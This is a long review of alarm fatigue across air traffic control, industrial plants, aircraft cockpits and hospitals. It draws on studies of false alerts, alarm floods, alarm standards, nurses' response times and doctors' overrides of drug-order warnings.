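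*Human Factors Analysis of Safety Alerts in Air Traffic Control* (Allendoerfer, Friedman-Berg and Pai, 2007) examined computer records and voice recordings from 22 US facilities. The sample contained 607 conflict alerts, which warn that two aircraft are about to come too close together, and 178 minimum-altitude warnings. Controllers did not respond to 62% of the conflict alerts in centres handling high-altitude traffic, or to 44% in facilities closer to airports. For altitude warnings, the figures were 91% and 61%. None of these unanswered alerts led to an operational error, the FAA's term for a controller allowing aircraft closer to each other or to an obstacle than the rules permit.

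When controllers did respond to a conflict, they acted before the alert 67% of the time. Allendoerfer and colleagues therefore estimated that between 81% and 87% of conflict alerts were a nuisance or unnecessary. The upper figure is close to the sum of the 62% of alerts that got no response and two-thirds of the other 38%, where the controller had already acted. This method treats every unanswered alert as unnecessary, so an alert that a controller wrongly left unanswered would count as a nuisance if the aircraft happened to miss each other by a safe distance. The lack of operational errors suggests that such mistakes were rare.

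The most direct field test of the cry-wolf effect came two years later, in *Conflict Alerts and False Alerts in En-Route Air Traffic Control* (Wickens, Rice and colleagues, 2009). The researchers studied radar tracks from around the time of 497 conflict alerts at five US facilities. (A journal version, *False alerts in air traffic control conflict alerting system*, covers 495 alerts.) For each alert, they determined whether it was true, whether an aircraft changed its path, how long the change took and whether the two aircraft came too close. They compared facilities with higher and lower false-alarm rates.

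Overall, 47% of the alerts were false, but facilities with more false alerts did not have more missed or delayed responses to true ones, or more losses of separation. Wickens and colleagues found that controllers often changed an aircraft's path before the alert went off. Controllers watch traffic on radar and plan ahead, so they don't depend on the alert to notice a conflict.

This is good evidence that a high false-alarm rate doesn't always make people ignore true alerts. But the comparison covered only five facilities, so it could have missed a modest effect. About half of the alerts were true, so the result is weak evidence about systems in which only one in fifty is. It is also weak evidence about people who wouldn't otherwise be looking at the case. And radar tracks can't show whether a controller who acted after an alert did so because of it.

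*The Impacts of Systematic False Alarms on Air Traffic Controllers' Situation Awareness*, a 2024 paper by Diack, Blundell and Li, describes a much less reliable system. Three experienced controllers reviewed 315 short-term conflict alerts recorded in West African upper airspace between January and November 2023. They judged 313 (99.4%) to be false, though the paper gives the figure as 99.9% in one place and 99.99% in others.

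Most of the false alerts came from a fault in combining two sources of position data. The system showed one aircraft as two tracks and then warned that the two were about to collide. In 229 cases it compared an aircraft with its own duplicate, and in 29 no real aircraft was involved. Controllers also caused some false alerts by closing an aircraft's electronic record just before it left their airspace, probably to reduce their workload.

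Of the 26 controllers surveyed, 73% said the false alerts increased their workload, and 38% said the alerts reduced their awareness of the traffic. About a quarter said they inhibited the alarms, while the rest analysed each one before acknowledging it. Yet the review found no incidents connected with a false or missed alert. Diack and colleagues suggest that controllers anticipated conflicts and relied on other, more accurate alerts.

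Both studies found that controllers can manage traffic safely despite many false alerts, but only the American one compared responses to true alerts. The West African data included just two true alerts in eleven months, too few to show whether controllers had become slower to respond. Alerts of any kind were also infrequent there, at about one a day for the whole airspace. Even so, a quarter of the controllers had stopped using the alert as a safeguard, which would matter if their own planning failed.

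Many nuisance alerts arise because the software doesn't take account of what the controller or pilot intends to do. Ruskin, Corvin and Rice (2021), in *A Handbook for Effective Signaling in Air Traffic Control*, describe aircraft on curved approaches to parallel runways, which may briefly point towards each other and set off a conflict alert even though their planned routes keep them apart. Controllers had no way to record in the system that they had seen a problem and dealt with it. Allendoerfer and colleagues proposed a snooze function that would silence an alert but bring it back if the situation met further criteria. This remedy would have been much narrower than the one at Guam, where the software silenced alerts for every aircraft in the area, including those that nobody had checked.

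### Alarm floods at Three Mile Island and Milford Haven

False alerts in air traffic control mostly come one at a time, but when something goes badly wrong in a power station or refinery, many alarms can go off within minutes. Engineers call this an alarm flood. Most of the alarms may be true, since one failed pump can disturb pressures, temperatures and flows across the plant, each with its own alarm.

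The accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania began at about 4 a.m. on 28 March 1979, when the pumps supplying water to the steam generators stopped. The reactor shut down automatically and a relief valve opened to reduce pressure, but the valve stuck open and let cooling water escape for more than two hours. A light on the control panel went out when the valve received the signal to close, so the operators thought the valve had closed. Other readings led them to believe the reactor had too much water, so they reduced the emergency supply, and part of the core melted.

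The presidential commission on the 1979 Three Mile Island accident, led by John Kemeny, found that more than 100 alarms went off in the accident's early stages. Operators couldn't suppress the unimportant ones to concentrate on the rest. The printer that logged alarms fell more than two and a half hours behind and at one point jammed. One operator told the commission that he would have liked to throw away the alarm panel because it gave him no useful information.

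Fewer alarms alone might not have saved the core, since the operators had no direct indication of the valve's position. The unusually hot pipe leading from the valve was an indirect indication, but they discounted it because a leak had kept the pipe hot for weeks. This resembles the cry-wolf effect, because a persistent minor fault had made a real sign of danger look normal.

On the morning of 24 July 1994, an electrical storm disturbed the Texaco refinery near Milford Haven, in Wales, and operators spent the next few hours trying to stabilise it. A valve was shut although the control system showed it as open. Liquid built up behind it and eventually overfilled the flare system, which burns off excess gas. A pipe broke, and about 20 tonnes of hydrocarbons escaped and formed a cloud, which exploded at 1.23 p.m. The explosion injured 26 people, none seriously.

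The UK's Health and Safety Executive reported that two operators had to recognise, acknowledge and act on 275 alarms in the last 10.7 minutes before the explosion, or one every 2.3 seconds. The plant had 2,040 configured alarms, and its designers had given 87% of them high priority, so the ranking did little to help operators choose which to handle first. The inquiry also criticised the displays for giving no clear overview of the process. The operators had hours to notice that more liquid was entering part of the plant than leaving it, but they spent much of that time dealing with individual symptoms.

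Habituation can't explain much of what happened in those last minutes, because even a fresh operator who trusted every alarm couldn't have investigated one every few seconds.

### Limits on alarms and a reason for each one

After Milford Haven, engineers began to consider the number of alarms when designing systems. The Engineering Equipment and Materials Users' Association, a British industry body, published its guide to alarm systems, EEMUA 191, in 1999. The International Society of Automation published a standard, ISA-18.2, in 2009 and revised it in 2016. Both documents set alarm targets per operator, because a plant-wide total doesn't show each person's workload.

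| Measure, per operator | Target in the guidance |
|---|---|
| Average rate in normal running | About 6 an hour is likely to be acceptable; about 12 is the most an operator can manage |
| Alarms in the ten minutes after a major upset (EEMUA) | Under 10 should be manageable; over 100 is excessive |
| Time spent in alarm floods, with more than 10 alarms in ten minutes (ISA) | Less than about 1% |
| Share of alarms at each priority (ISA, three levels) | About 80% low, 15% medium, 5% high |

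At Milford Haven, each of the two operators faced the equivalent of about 128 alarms in ten minutes. The guidance suggests that operators are likely to abandon the alarm system at that rate. The targets come largely from engineering judgement and operators' experience, so a plant with seven alarms an hour isn't measurably less safe than one with six. An average can also hide a short flood of alarms, so both documents have separate measures for busy periods.

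ISA-18.2 also restricts alarms to signals that indicate an equipment fault, a process deviation or another abnormal condition requiring a timely response from the operator. Plants apply this definition through a review called alarm rationalisation. Engineers and experienced operators examine each proposed and existing alarm and record its likely cause, what the operator should do, how long she has and what will happen if she does nothing. If the signal requires no action from her, it shouldn't be an alarm, though the computer can still log it. The consequences and the time available determine the alarm's priority.

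Engineers also look for alarms that repeat because a reading hovers around its limit. They can add a short delay, or require the reading to move well back inside the limit before the alarm can sound again. They can also set rules to suppress alarms that are irrelevant in the plant's current state, such as a low-flow alarm on a pump that operators have deliberately stopped. An operator may also "shelve" an alarm, which silences it temporarily under controls that include a record and a time limit. At Guam, a temporary change that had no record or time limit had lasted two and a half years.

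In the mid-2000s, many plants had far more alarms than these targets allowed. Matrikon, a company that sold alarm-management software, reported averages of about 1,200 alarms a day per operator in oil and gas, 1,500 in petrochemicals and 2,000 in power generation, against a target of about 144. Peak rates ranged from 180 to 350 alarms in ten minutes. Matrikon had a commercial interest in showing that plants needed help, and its sample may have included many that already knew they had a problem.

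In 2005, the Abnormal Situation Management Consortium, a group of process companies led by Honeywell, compared its members' control rooms with the EEMUA targets. It found the target for normal running achievable, but judged the target after an upset difficult to meet with the technology of the time. Removing needless alarms reduces the everyday load, but a serious failure can still trigger hundreds of alarms that each passed review individually. These results are two decades old, so they don't show how many plants meet the targets now.

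### Warnings, cautions and advisories in aircraft

A pilot can't postpone a flight to work through a backlog, so aircraft designers have to decide in advance which alerts should come first. The US certification rule for large aircraft, 14 CFR 25.1322, ranks them by how quickly the crew must know and act:

| Level | Crew must know | Crew must act | Colour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warning | Immediately | Immediately | Red |
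| Caution | Immediately | Later | Amber or yellow |
| Advisory | Yes, but not necessarily at once | Possibly later | Any except red or green |

The rule requires warnings and cautions to attract attention through at least two senses, such as sight and hearing. Designers must also minimise false and nuisance alerts, and crews must be able to detect and understand alerts even when several occur together. If a fault in the alerting system produces a distracting signal, pilots must have a way to silence it that they could not operate by accident or out of habit. The display must then show clearly that the alert is suppressed.

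Air traffic control had no equivalent ranking across all its signals, and Ruskin and colleagues proposed one with four levels, from immediate danger down to equipment faults. A ranking helps only if designers use the top level sparingly, as Milford Haven showed. It also can't help when one fault sets off several urgent alerts and none of them identifies the cause.

That happened on two Boeing 737 MAX flights, Lion Air 610 in October 2018 and Ethiopian Airlines 302 in March 2019, in which 346 people died. On each aircraft, a sensor that measures the angle of the wing to the oncoming air gave a false reading. The reading activated MCAS, software that repeatedly pushed the nose down. It also set off a stall warning that shook the captain's control column, and it made the airspeed and altitude displays on the two sides of the cockpit disagree.

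When Boeing assessed the danger of MCAS activating by mistake, it assumed that pilots would promptly recognise the unwanted nose-down movement and counter it with the controls, the trim switches and, if necessary, the switches that cut power to the trim motor. In September 2019 the Board reported that Boeing's simulator tests had reproduced this movement but not the sensor failure that triggered it on the accident flights, so the test pilots didn't face the other alerts that the failure would cause. The crews on those flights had to interpret all of these alerts at once, and they didn't respond as Boeing had assumed.

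Staff of the US House transportation committee also reported in 2020 that Boeing had evidence against its assumption years before the crashes. In a 2012 simulator session, one of its test pilots took more than ten seconds to respond to an unwanted MCAS activation and considered the result catastrophic. One slow response doesn't show how pilots in general would behave, but it gave Boeing a reason to test more pilots under realistic conditions.

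The crew that flew the same Lion Air aircraft the day before had faced a similar failure and landed safely after using the switches that cut power to the trim motor. An extra pilot in the cockpit helped them work out what to do. The correct response was possible, but that doesn't mean a manufacturer could count on every crew to find it within seconds. The Board recommended that the FAA require manufacturers to consider all the alerts a failure could cause when they estimate how pilots will respond, and to design systems that help crews find the cause and decide what to do first.

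The 737 MAX didn't have to meet all of the alerting rule, because its design was based on a 1960s aircraft and the FAA accepted Boeing's argument that full compliance would be impractical. In 2020 Congress set a deadline of December 2022, after which the FAA could not certify new airliners without a compliant alerting system. Congress then lifted the deadline for the remaining MAX versions, provided that Boeing added another source of data on the wings' angle to the airflow and a way for pilots to shut off false stall and overspeed warnings.

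## Bedside alarms in hospitals, from 2010

Hospital monitors rank their alarms by urgency, much as aircraft do. In January 2010 an 89-year-old man died at Massachusetts General Hospital in Boston after someone inadvertently left off the crisis alarm, the most urgent alarm on his heart monitor. His heart slowed over 20 minutes and then stopped. Lower-level alarms beeped at the central nurses' station and messages scrolled across three hallway signs, but none of the ten nurses on duty could recall hearing or seeing them. Federal investigators concluded that alarm fatigue had contributed to the death, according to The Boston Globe's *Alarm fatigue linked to patient's death at Massachusetts General Hospital* (2010).

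Within a day, the hospital disabled the off switch on all 1,100 of its heart monitors. *Heart alarm was off; device issues spotlight a growing national problem* (Kowalczyk, 2010) reported that it also temporarily assigned a nurse in each unit to listen for alarms, because it feared that staff couldn't always hear them over the noise of a busy ward. Noise is a different explanation from fatigue, since a nurse who never heard an alarm hasn't learned to ignore it. Either could explain why the nurses didn't recall the alarms.

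Investigators also applied the label "alarm fatigue" to other deaths with various causes. The Massachusetts Nurses Association's *State reports detail 11 patient deaths linked to alarm fatigue in Massachusetts* describes one patient whose monitor apparently malfunctioned and sent no alarms to the nurses' station, and another whose monitor sounded only a soft alarm when its wires came loose. Kowalczyk (2011) reported that staff at a third hospital felt no urgency about low- and mid-level alarms. Only the third case clearly involves people discounting alarms they had noticed.

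### What the Joint Commission required

The Joint Commission, which accredits US hospitals, made alarms one of its safety goals in 2003 and 2004 but dropped the goal in 2005 because it thought the problem had received enough attention. In April 2013 it issued a warning to hospitals, *Medical device alarm safety in hospitals*, which reported 98 alarm-related events between January 2009 and June 2012, 80 of them fatal. Staff inappropriately turned alarms off in 36 of the events. The alarm system was missing or inadequate in 30, people couldn't hear the alarm everywhere they needed to in 25, and the settings were wrong in 21. The Commission called alarm fatigue the most common contributing factor but gave no number for it. Hospitals had reported most of these events voluntarily, and the Commission warned against using them to estimate how often such events happen.

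The Joint Commission's *Alarm system safety* (2013) set out a new two-stage safety goal, which took effect in January 2014. Hospital leaders had to make alarm safety a priority by July 2014 and decide during 2014 which alarms mattered most. From January 2016, hospitals also needed policies on suitable alarm settings, on who could change or switch off an alarm, and on how staff should respond, and had to train staff to use the alarms. The goal covered devices such as heart monitors and ventilators but not the warnings that prescribing software shows to doctors.

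Unlike the industrial standards, the goal set no target for alarms per person, and it didn't require hospitals to measure response times. Some of the people the Commission consulted had objected that nobody agreed on what worked. The Commission kept alarm safety among its safety goals when it reorganised them in January 2026, and OR Manager's *Joint Commission releases National Performance Goal briefs* (2025) reported that the change brought no new requirements.

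### Two and a half million alarms in a month

*Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices* (Drew, Harris and colleagues, 2014) recorded every alarm from the bedside monitors in five adult intensive care units at the University of California, San Francisco, during March 2013. The monitors produced 2,558,760 alarms for 461 patients. Most were silent text messages, but 381,560 were audible, or 187 per occupied bed per day. A nurse looking after two patients would hear an alarm about every four minutes on average.

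Four nurse scientists then judged 12,671 alarms for six abnormal heart rhythms, using the recorded heart signals, blood pressure and oxygen readings. They found that 88.8% were false. One patient produced 45% of these alarms, but even if all of those were false, about 80% of the other patients' alarms were too. About a third of the alarms for ventricular fibrillation, in which the heart quivers and stops pumping, were false, compared with 95% of those for a much milder rhythm called accelerated ventricular rhythm. The six types made up only about 3% of the audible alarms, so the 88.8% figure doesn't describe hospital alarms in general. The researchers judged only alarms that had gone off, so the number of missed emergencies is unknown.

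Settings that didn't suit the patient caused many of the alarms. One patient had atrial fibrillation, a persistent irregular heartbeat, with an average heart rate of 130 to 135. The hospital's default limit was 130, so the monitor raised 15,433 alarms for high heart rate, plus 15,296 for the irregular rhythm, which staff already knew about. That came to 211 alarms an hour for six days. A nurse could have raised the limit to 150 and turned the rhythm alarm into a silent message, but nobody did.

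Default settings can also add alarms for conditions that need no treatment. The manufacturer had set accelerated ventricular rhythm to appear as a silent message, but the hospital had changed it to an audible warning, which sounded 4,361 times in the month. Another 854,901 alarms, a third of the total, concerned extra heartbeats. Doctors in the late 1960s thought these beats led to lethal rhythms and treated them with drugs. A trial published in 1989 found that such drugs were associated with more deaths than a placebo. The monitors still reported the beats 24 years later, though the hospital had made those reports silent.

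The software that detects heartbeats caused other false alarms. A monitor records the heart's electrical signal from several angles, called leads, and the signal may be weak in some of them. If the software misses weak beats, it sounds an alarm for a paused or stopped heart. Drew and colleagues could see heartbeats in at least one lead during 91% of the false alarms for a stopped heart. Movement can have the opposite effect. When a patient brushes his teeth, for example, the signal can look like a dangerously fast rhythm in all leads but one. Software that compared all seven leads could have avoided many of these errors.

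Some patients' heartbeats are also harder for the software to interpret. An electrical conduction fault or a pacemaker can make ordinary beats look as though they start in the wrong part of the heart. The monitors had a mode for pacemakers, but staff had switched it on for only a third of the patients who needed it.

Only 9% of the false rhythm alarms came with a poor signal, so poor contact between the skin and the electrodes was a less important cause than many people had assumed. The Joint Commission had recommended changing electrodes on schedule to reduce nuisance alarms, but new electrodes don't prevent alarms caused by badly chosen limits or patient movement.

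### Does a run of useless alarms slow nurses down?

Drew and colleagues counted alarms but didn't observe how nurses responded. Bonafide, Lin and colleagues filmed nurses' responses for their 2015 paper, *Association Between Exposure to Nonactionable Physiologic Monitor Alarms and Response Time*. They filmed 40 sessions with 36 nurses at the Children's Hospital of Philadelphia, half in intensive care and half on a general ward, for a total of 210 hours. Cameras covered the patient, the monitor, the doors and the windows. The researchers measured response time from the start of an alarm until the nurse entered the room or looked in.

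An alarm was actionable if it correctly described the child's condition and led staff, or should have led them, to intervene or consult a colleague. By this definition, 87% of the alarms about patients' conditions in intensive care and 99% on the ward were non-actionable. The researchers grouped potentially critical alarms by the number of non-actionable ones the same child had produced in the previous two hours. They included only alarms that went off when no clinician was in the room.

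| Non-actionable alarms in previous two hours | Half answered within | 90% answered within | Typical time estimated by statistical model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intensive care, 0–29 | 1.6 min | 18.6 min | 2.8 min |
| Intensive care, 30–79 | 6.3 min | 22.5 min | 5.3 min |
| Intensive care, 80 or more | 16.0 min | 32.0 min | 8.5 min |
| Ward, 0–29 | 9.8 min | 25.0 min | 7.7 min |
| Ward, 30–79 | 11.6 min | 44.6 min | 11.5 min |
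| Ward, 80 or more | 8.3 min | 63.8 min | 15.6 min |

In intensive care, responses slowed steadily as the number of alarms rose. On the ward, the median response time was shortest after 80 or more alarms, and the slowing appeared only among the later responses. The model's estimates rose in both places, but the difference between the two higher groups was not statistically significant in either.

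Alarm fatigue could explain this pattern, as Bonafide and colleagues said, but so could a heavy workload. A child who sets off 80 alarms in two hours may also need more care, and may have a nurse who is busy with other patients. The sample was too small to adjust for such differences. The nurse might also know why this child's alarm keeps sounding, in which case waiting is reasonable. Nurses away from the bedside had little other information, because the text message on their phones gave only the room number and the word "monitor".

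### Which alarms nurses answered quickly

A larger study by the same group, published in 2017, could separate some of these influences. It covered 551 hours of video from one medical unit, with 38 nurses and 100 children. The monitors raised 11,745 alarms, of which 50, or 0.4%, were actionable. The adjusted median response time was 10.4 minutes, and Healio's *Nurse response time to alarms varies based on intuition* (2017) gives these comparisons:

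| Circumstance | Response time | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Alarm for a lethal heart rhythm | 1.2 min | 10.4 min for other alarms |
| Nurse caring for one patient | 3.5 min | 10.6 min with more than two |
| Nurse with under a year's experience | 4.4 min | 8.8 min with more |
| Child on the complex care service | 5.3 min | 11.1 min for other children |
| Child had earlier alarms that needed intervention | 5.5 min | 10.7 min without such alarms |
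| No family in the room | 6.3 min | 11.7 min with family present |

The number of non-actionable alarms in the previous two hours made no difference. This weakens the case for short-term fatigue on wards, where the 2015 evidence was already mixed. The later study didn't cover intensive care, so the question remains open there.

Much of the variation looks like sensible prioritising. A lethal heart rhythm needs help immediately, a child who needed intervention earlier may need it again, and a parent at the bedside can call for help. Bonafide and colleagues proposed that nurses use such cues to judge how likely an alarm is to be life-threatening. Children's Hospital of Philadelphia's own account, *How Can We Improve Nurse Response Times to Bedside Alarms?*, adds that nurses answered actionable alarms in under a minute on average. HealthDay reported that the delays did not endanger any of the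 100 children.

That is good evidence that nurses can be slow to respond on average and still respond quickly to the alarms that matter. But 50 actionable alarms are too few to rule out an occasional disastrous delay. The definition of "actionable" may also have made nurses seem quicker to respond to important alarms than they were. If the researchers used their 2015 definition, an alarm could have counted as actionable because a nurse arrived quickly and intervened, even if the child would have recovered without help.

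Good judgement doesn't explain all of the results. Response times rose by 15% with each hour of a shift, according to HealthExec's *Nurse response times vary with pediatric monitor alarms*. If that rate held for eight hours, responses would take about three times as long at the end as at the start. Alarms don't become less important later in a shift, so tiredness or a backlog of other tasks is a better explanation. The difference between nurses with one patient and those with more than two also suggests that nurses were short of time.

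The effect of experience is harder to interpret. The researchers suggested that useless alarms heard over years might matter more than those heard in the previous two hours. But experienced nurses may have learned how rarely these alarms need action, or hospitals may give them more demanding patients. A study that followed the same nurses through their first few years would help, especially if it measured whether their responses to actionable alarms also slowed.

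Healio's *Nurse response rate to monitor alarms low in hospital pediatric units* (2019) described another study, in which nurses in a general hospital's children's unit didn't respond to 67% of monitor alarms, often because they judged that no further assessment or treatment was necessary. As with overrides of drug alerts, this percentage is impossible to judge without knowing how many of those decisions were right.

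### Fewer alarms, and what came of it

A single change to a default alarm setting affects every patient. After Drew and colleagues' study, their hospital silenced alarms for accelerated ventricular rhythm, which they expected to remove more than 4,000 audible alarms a month. Staff would lose little, since guidelines recommend no treatment for that rhythm. But those alarms were only about 1% of the audible total, so the hospital would need many such changes before nurses noticed much difference.

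If a monitor waits before sounding an alarm, problems that quickly resolve themselves don't trigger one. *Evaluation of Pulse Oximetry Alarm Fatigue and the Impact of SpO2 Thresholds*, a 2026 study of a Kenyan newborn unit, recorded 565,413 alarms from devices that measure blood oxygen and pulse, and 87% lasted 30 seconds or less. Drew and colleagues cite an analysis by Welch, which estimated that waiting 15 seconds instead of 5 could cut alarms by 70%. But Welch used stored recordings and had no data on how a longer wait would affect patients.

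The right delay depends on the condition. Drew and colleagues found 168 true alarms for ventricular tachycardia, a fast heart rhythm that can be fatal, after excluding one patient whose implanted device stopped each episode. Only 25 episodes lasted at least 10 seconds, so a 10-second delay would have removed 85% of these true alarms. A 30-second delay would have left only 12, but all 12 were cardiac arrests, and staff would have been alerted to each one half a minute later.

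Hospitals can also adjust limits for individual patients or stop monitoring those who no longer need it. Before-and-after projects have reported large reductions in alarms from such changes. Alarms fell from 168 to 84 per patient per day after one adult intensive care unit introduced a nightly alarm round, and from 180 to 40 after a package of measures elsewhere. The Massachusetts Nurses Association's *‘Alarm fatigue’ a factor in 2nd death* reports that Johns Hopkins Hospital reduced one unit's alarms from 300 to 100 per patient per day by removing those caused by movement and by slight changes in patients' condition. A nurse there with three patients would still face 300 a day. Without comparison units, such projects can't show how much of the reduction came from the intervention rather than from a change in the patients.

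*Safety Huddle Intervention for Reducing Physiologic Monitor Alarms*, published in 2018, describes a randomised trial at the Children's Hospital of Philadelphia. The hospital paired eight wards and tossed a coin to decide which ward in each pair would discuss alarms at its daily safety meeting, with the other as a comparison. On weekdays, staff on the wards discussing alarms received a sheet showing up to four children with the most urgent alarms in the previous four hours. They agreed on changes in 362 of 580 discussions and carried out the changes in 346 cases. Most often they stopped monitoring the child altogether, or monitored only when the child was asleep or unsupervised.

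Children whose alarms the staff discussed had 135 fewer alarms a day afterwards. Children with many alarms whom staff did not discuss also had 38 fewer, probably because the researchers had picked both groups when their counts were unusually high. The difference between the two reductions was 97 alarms a day. But the wards as a whole had no fewer alarms than the comparison wards. Staff discussed an average of only 0.85 children per ward per day, which the researchers estimated would cut a typical ward's alarms by about 5%, and new patients with frequent alarms kept arriving.

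The researchers checked for harm and found no cardiac or respiratory arrests among the children discussed. Emergency teams responded to 26 other episodes, but the researchers linked none of them to the changes. This is reassuring, but with only 346 changes, the true rate of related emergencies could still be as high as about one in 115 changes.

The trial didn't measure response times, and its report cites the earlier projects only for their alarm counts. Together, the trial and the projects show that hospitals can reduce alarms, at least for selected patients, but not that nurses then answer the remaining alarms faster or that fewer patients die. Deaths from missed alarms are so rare in a single hospital that a trial there would have difficulty showing an effect on deaths.

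*Effectiveness of application of a manual for improvement of alarms management* describes a project that tried to change how intensive care nurses responded to alarms instead of reducing the number of alarms. After the nurses received a manual, the share of effective responses rose from 38.9% to 46.9%. A response was effective if the nurse checked the alarm, interpreted the signs and then dealt with the cause or informed a doctor. Ignoring an alarm without investigating it counted as ineffective, so part of the gain could come from nurses spending more time on harmless alarms.

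A moderate reduction in alarms would also do little to raise the share that are actionable. In the 2017 video study, 0.4% of alarms were actionable. If the unit had removed half of its alarms without losing any actionable ones, the share would have risen only to 0.9%. To make one alarm in ten actionable, it would have had to remove about 96% of them. Nurses who respond according to that share would have almost as much reason to wait after alarms were halved as before, though they would be interrupted less and their patients might sleep better.

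### Asking nurses whether they are fatigued

Many hospitals and researchers measure alarm fatigue with questionnaires, which are far cheaper than video. Michels and colleagues counted 27 measures in their 2025 review, and this variety makes results hard to compare. If one hospital asks nurses about irritation and another asks about ignored alarms, their scores may differ even if the nurses behave the same way.

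A better questionnaire would still depend on what nurses notice and remember. The ten nurses at Massachusetts General couldn't recall the alarms, and a nurse who doesn't notice alarms may report no fatigue. A nurse who quickly and correctly judges alarms to be harmless, and leaves them unanswered, might get a high fatigue score. People's opinions of their own hospitals can also be unreliable. In a 2012 Joint Commission survey, 70% of respondents thought their hospital managed alarms effectively, but fewer than half had a hospital-wide process for doing so.

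Questionnaires can show whether alarms distress staff, and that distress would be reason enough to reduce them. To find out whether patients are safer, hospitals need to know how quickly staff respond to the few alarms that require action. Collecting those data takes many hours of video. The Philadelphia team's 551 hours contained one actionable alarm for every 11 hours.

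## Drug-order warnings and why doctors dismiss them, from the 2000s

Warnings about drug orders are easier to study than bedside alarms. A bedside alarm may sound while the nurse is in another room, so a slow response doesn't show what she thought of it. A drug-order warning appears on the screen where a doctor is already working, usually halfway through an order, and she has to respond before she can go on. The software logs each warning and response, so researchers can count millions of overrides.

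### How the software checks an order

A doctor who prescribes by computer chooses a drug, a dose and a schedule. The software checks the order against a drug database and the patient's record for a dose above the usual limit, a second order for the same drug, a recorded allergy, or a dangerous interaction with something the patient already takes. If it finds one, a warning box interrupts the doctor. She can cancel the order, change it, or override the warning and continue. Some systems also prompt her for a reason when she overrides.

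Hospitals expected that having doctors type their orders would end the misreading of handwriting, and that the warnings would catch mistakes before the patient got the drug. Many Dutch hospital pharmacies already typed doctors' handwritten orders into software that checked them, but often after the patient had taken the drug. *Drug Safety Alerting in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Heleen van der Sijs, 2009) cites an American study in which serious medication errors that nobody intercepted fell by 86% with computer ordering. That took four and a half years of measuring errors and adjusting the software, so a hospital couldn't expect the same result immediately.

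Van der Sijs led the project that brought computer ordering to Erasmus MC, a university hospital in Rotterdam. By 2003 doctors there were complaining that most of the warnings were useless and admitting they often overrode them without reading them.

### Override rates from 49% to 99%

In 2006 van der Sijs and three colleagues reviewed 17 publications on the problem, nine of which gave override rates. Doctors overrode between 49% and 96% of warnings in most categories. The main exception was warnings about serious overdoses. Doctors overrode about a quarter of these, perhaps because an overdose is often a typing error that they are glad to correct. Override rates were high for renewed prescriptions, drugs applied to the skin and vaguely recorded allergies.

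Two more recent studies found rates close to the top of that range or above it. Masud, Cimino and Colicchio (2026), in *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions*, counted 101,492 allergy warnings at a large hospital in Birmingham, Alabama, in 2023. Doctors and other prescribers overrode 98.9% of them. *Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts* reports an override rate of 95% for 4.4 million warnings in two Saudi hospitals. The software there produced 323 warnings for every 100 drugs doctors ordered for inpatients. These studies cover different hospitals and types of warning, so they don't show that doctors have become more dismissive.

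Fewer than one in ten of the Birmingham warnings concerned the exact drug on the patient's allergy list. The rest concerned a different drug from the same class or a related group, so ordering codeine for a patient with a recorded reaction to morphine would set off a warning. The recorded reaction was often itching, a rash or nausea. But prescribers also overrode 98.5% of the warnings that listed a potentially life-threatening reaction, so severity made almost no difference to whether they overrode a warning.

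The reasons doctors give for overriding warnings are hard to trust. Doctors in Birmingham told Masud and colleagues informally that they expect the warnings and pick a meaningless reason, such as the default option. *An Evaluation of Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts Produced by Clinical Decision Support Systems* (Alanazi, Alalawi and Aldosari, 2023) found that doctors in another Saudi hospital overrode 92% of interaction warnings. In a third of those overrides, doctors said they would monitor the patient as the warning recommended, and in another 27% they said they would adjust the dose as recommended. Doctors who did so would have followed the advice even though the log showed an override, but the study didn't check whether any did.

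### Overload or desensitisation

Ancker and colleagues tested two explanations for high override rates against each other. One was cognitive overload, in which clinicians receive more information than they have the time or attention to sort. The other was desensitisation, also called habituation.

The study used records of 430,803 visits to a network of health centres between January 2010 and June 2013. The software had shown the 112 clinicians about 1.6 million alerts. About 1.27 million were reminders about recommended care, such as vaccinations and diabetes tests, which usually appeared when a clinician opened the patient's record. The other 326,000 were warnings about drug interactions and allergies. The typical clinician accepted 19% of the more than 4,000 reminders they received each year, but almost none of the nearly 1,000 drug warnings.

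Nobody had a validated way to measure overload from such records, so Ancker and colleagues devised their own. They measured workload by the number of patients and visits each clinician had per year, and complexity by the number of alerts per visit and the number of illnesses the patients had. They couldn't read 1.6 million alerts to find the useless ones, so they counted repeats, meaning alerts the same clinician had already seen for the same patient that year. About a quarter of reminders and a third of drug warnings were repeats.

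The amount of work made no difference to acceptance. Acceptance fell by 30% with each extra reminder per visit and by 10% with each five-point rise in the share of repeats. If the extra reminders caused the 30% drop, a clinic would get the most acceptances by showing about three per visit, close to the 3.2 that the typical clinician already received. A fourth would lower total acceptances by about 7%.

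There are good reasons to doubt that the link is causal. Ancker and colleagues calculated an average acceptance rate for each clinician, so their figures compare clinicians who received many reminders with those who received few, and don't show how one clinician's behaviour changes between a quiet visit and a busy one. Clinicians who receive more reminders may also receive worse ones, for instance because their patients have several illnesses and the standard advice for each doesn't suit them.

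Overriding may also cause the extra reminders. If a doctor dismisses a vaccine reminder and the patient goes unvaccinated, the software may well show it again at the next visit. Doctors who accept few reminders would then get more of them, and more repeats, even if none of the doctors was overloaded.

One reason for this caution is that clinicians who received more drug warnings per visit accepted more reminders, by a factor of 1.9 for each extra warning, although overload should have made them accept fewer. Ancker and colleagues suggest that an unmeasured difference between patients, such as the number of drugs they take, may explain this. If so, another unmeasured difference could account for a 30% drop in acceptance.

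Other results fit the idea that clinicians discount alerts that tell them nothing new. Nurse practitioners, who have less training in pharmacology than doctors, were over four times as likely to accept a drug warning, though they still accepted only 0.9%. Clinicians overrode 88% of repeated reminders for the same patient if they had overridden the first one, compared with 52% if they had accepted it. *Overrides of medication alerts in ambulatory care* found that clinicians' odds of accepting an interaction warning were about 97% lower if the patient had already received the drug.

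To test desensitisation, Ancker and colleagues looked for reminders that began during the study and ran for at least six months. Only six had enough data, from 46 clinicians, and only one of those showed the early peak and later fall that habituation would produce. That reminder was for flu vaccination in people over 65, and the fall probably happened because more patients had already been vaccinated elsewhere by then. Two others showed a six-month rise followed by a slow decline, and three showed no clear pattern.

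This test would miss a more general kind of habituation. The clinicians were already dismissing thousands of alerts a year when the new reminders began. If they had stopped reading alerts altogether, their response rate to a new reminder would have been low from the first day and could not have fallen much further. Ancker and colleagues acknowledge that heavy exposure may have hidden both effects.

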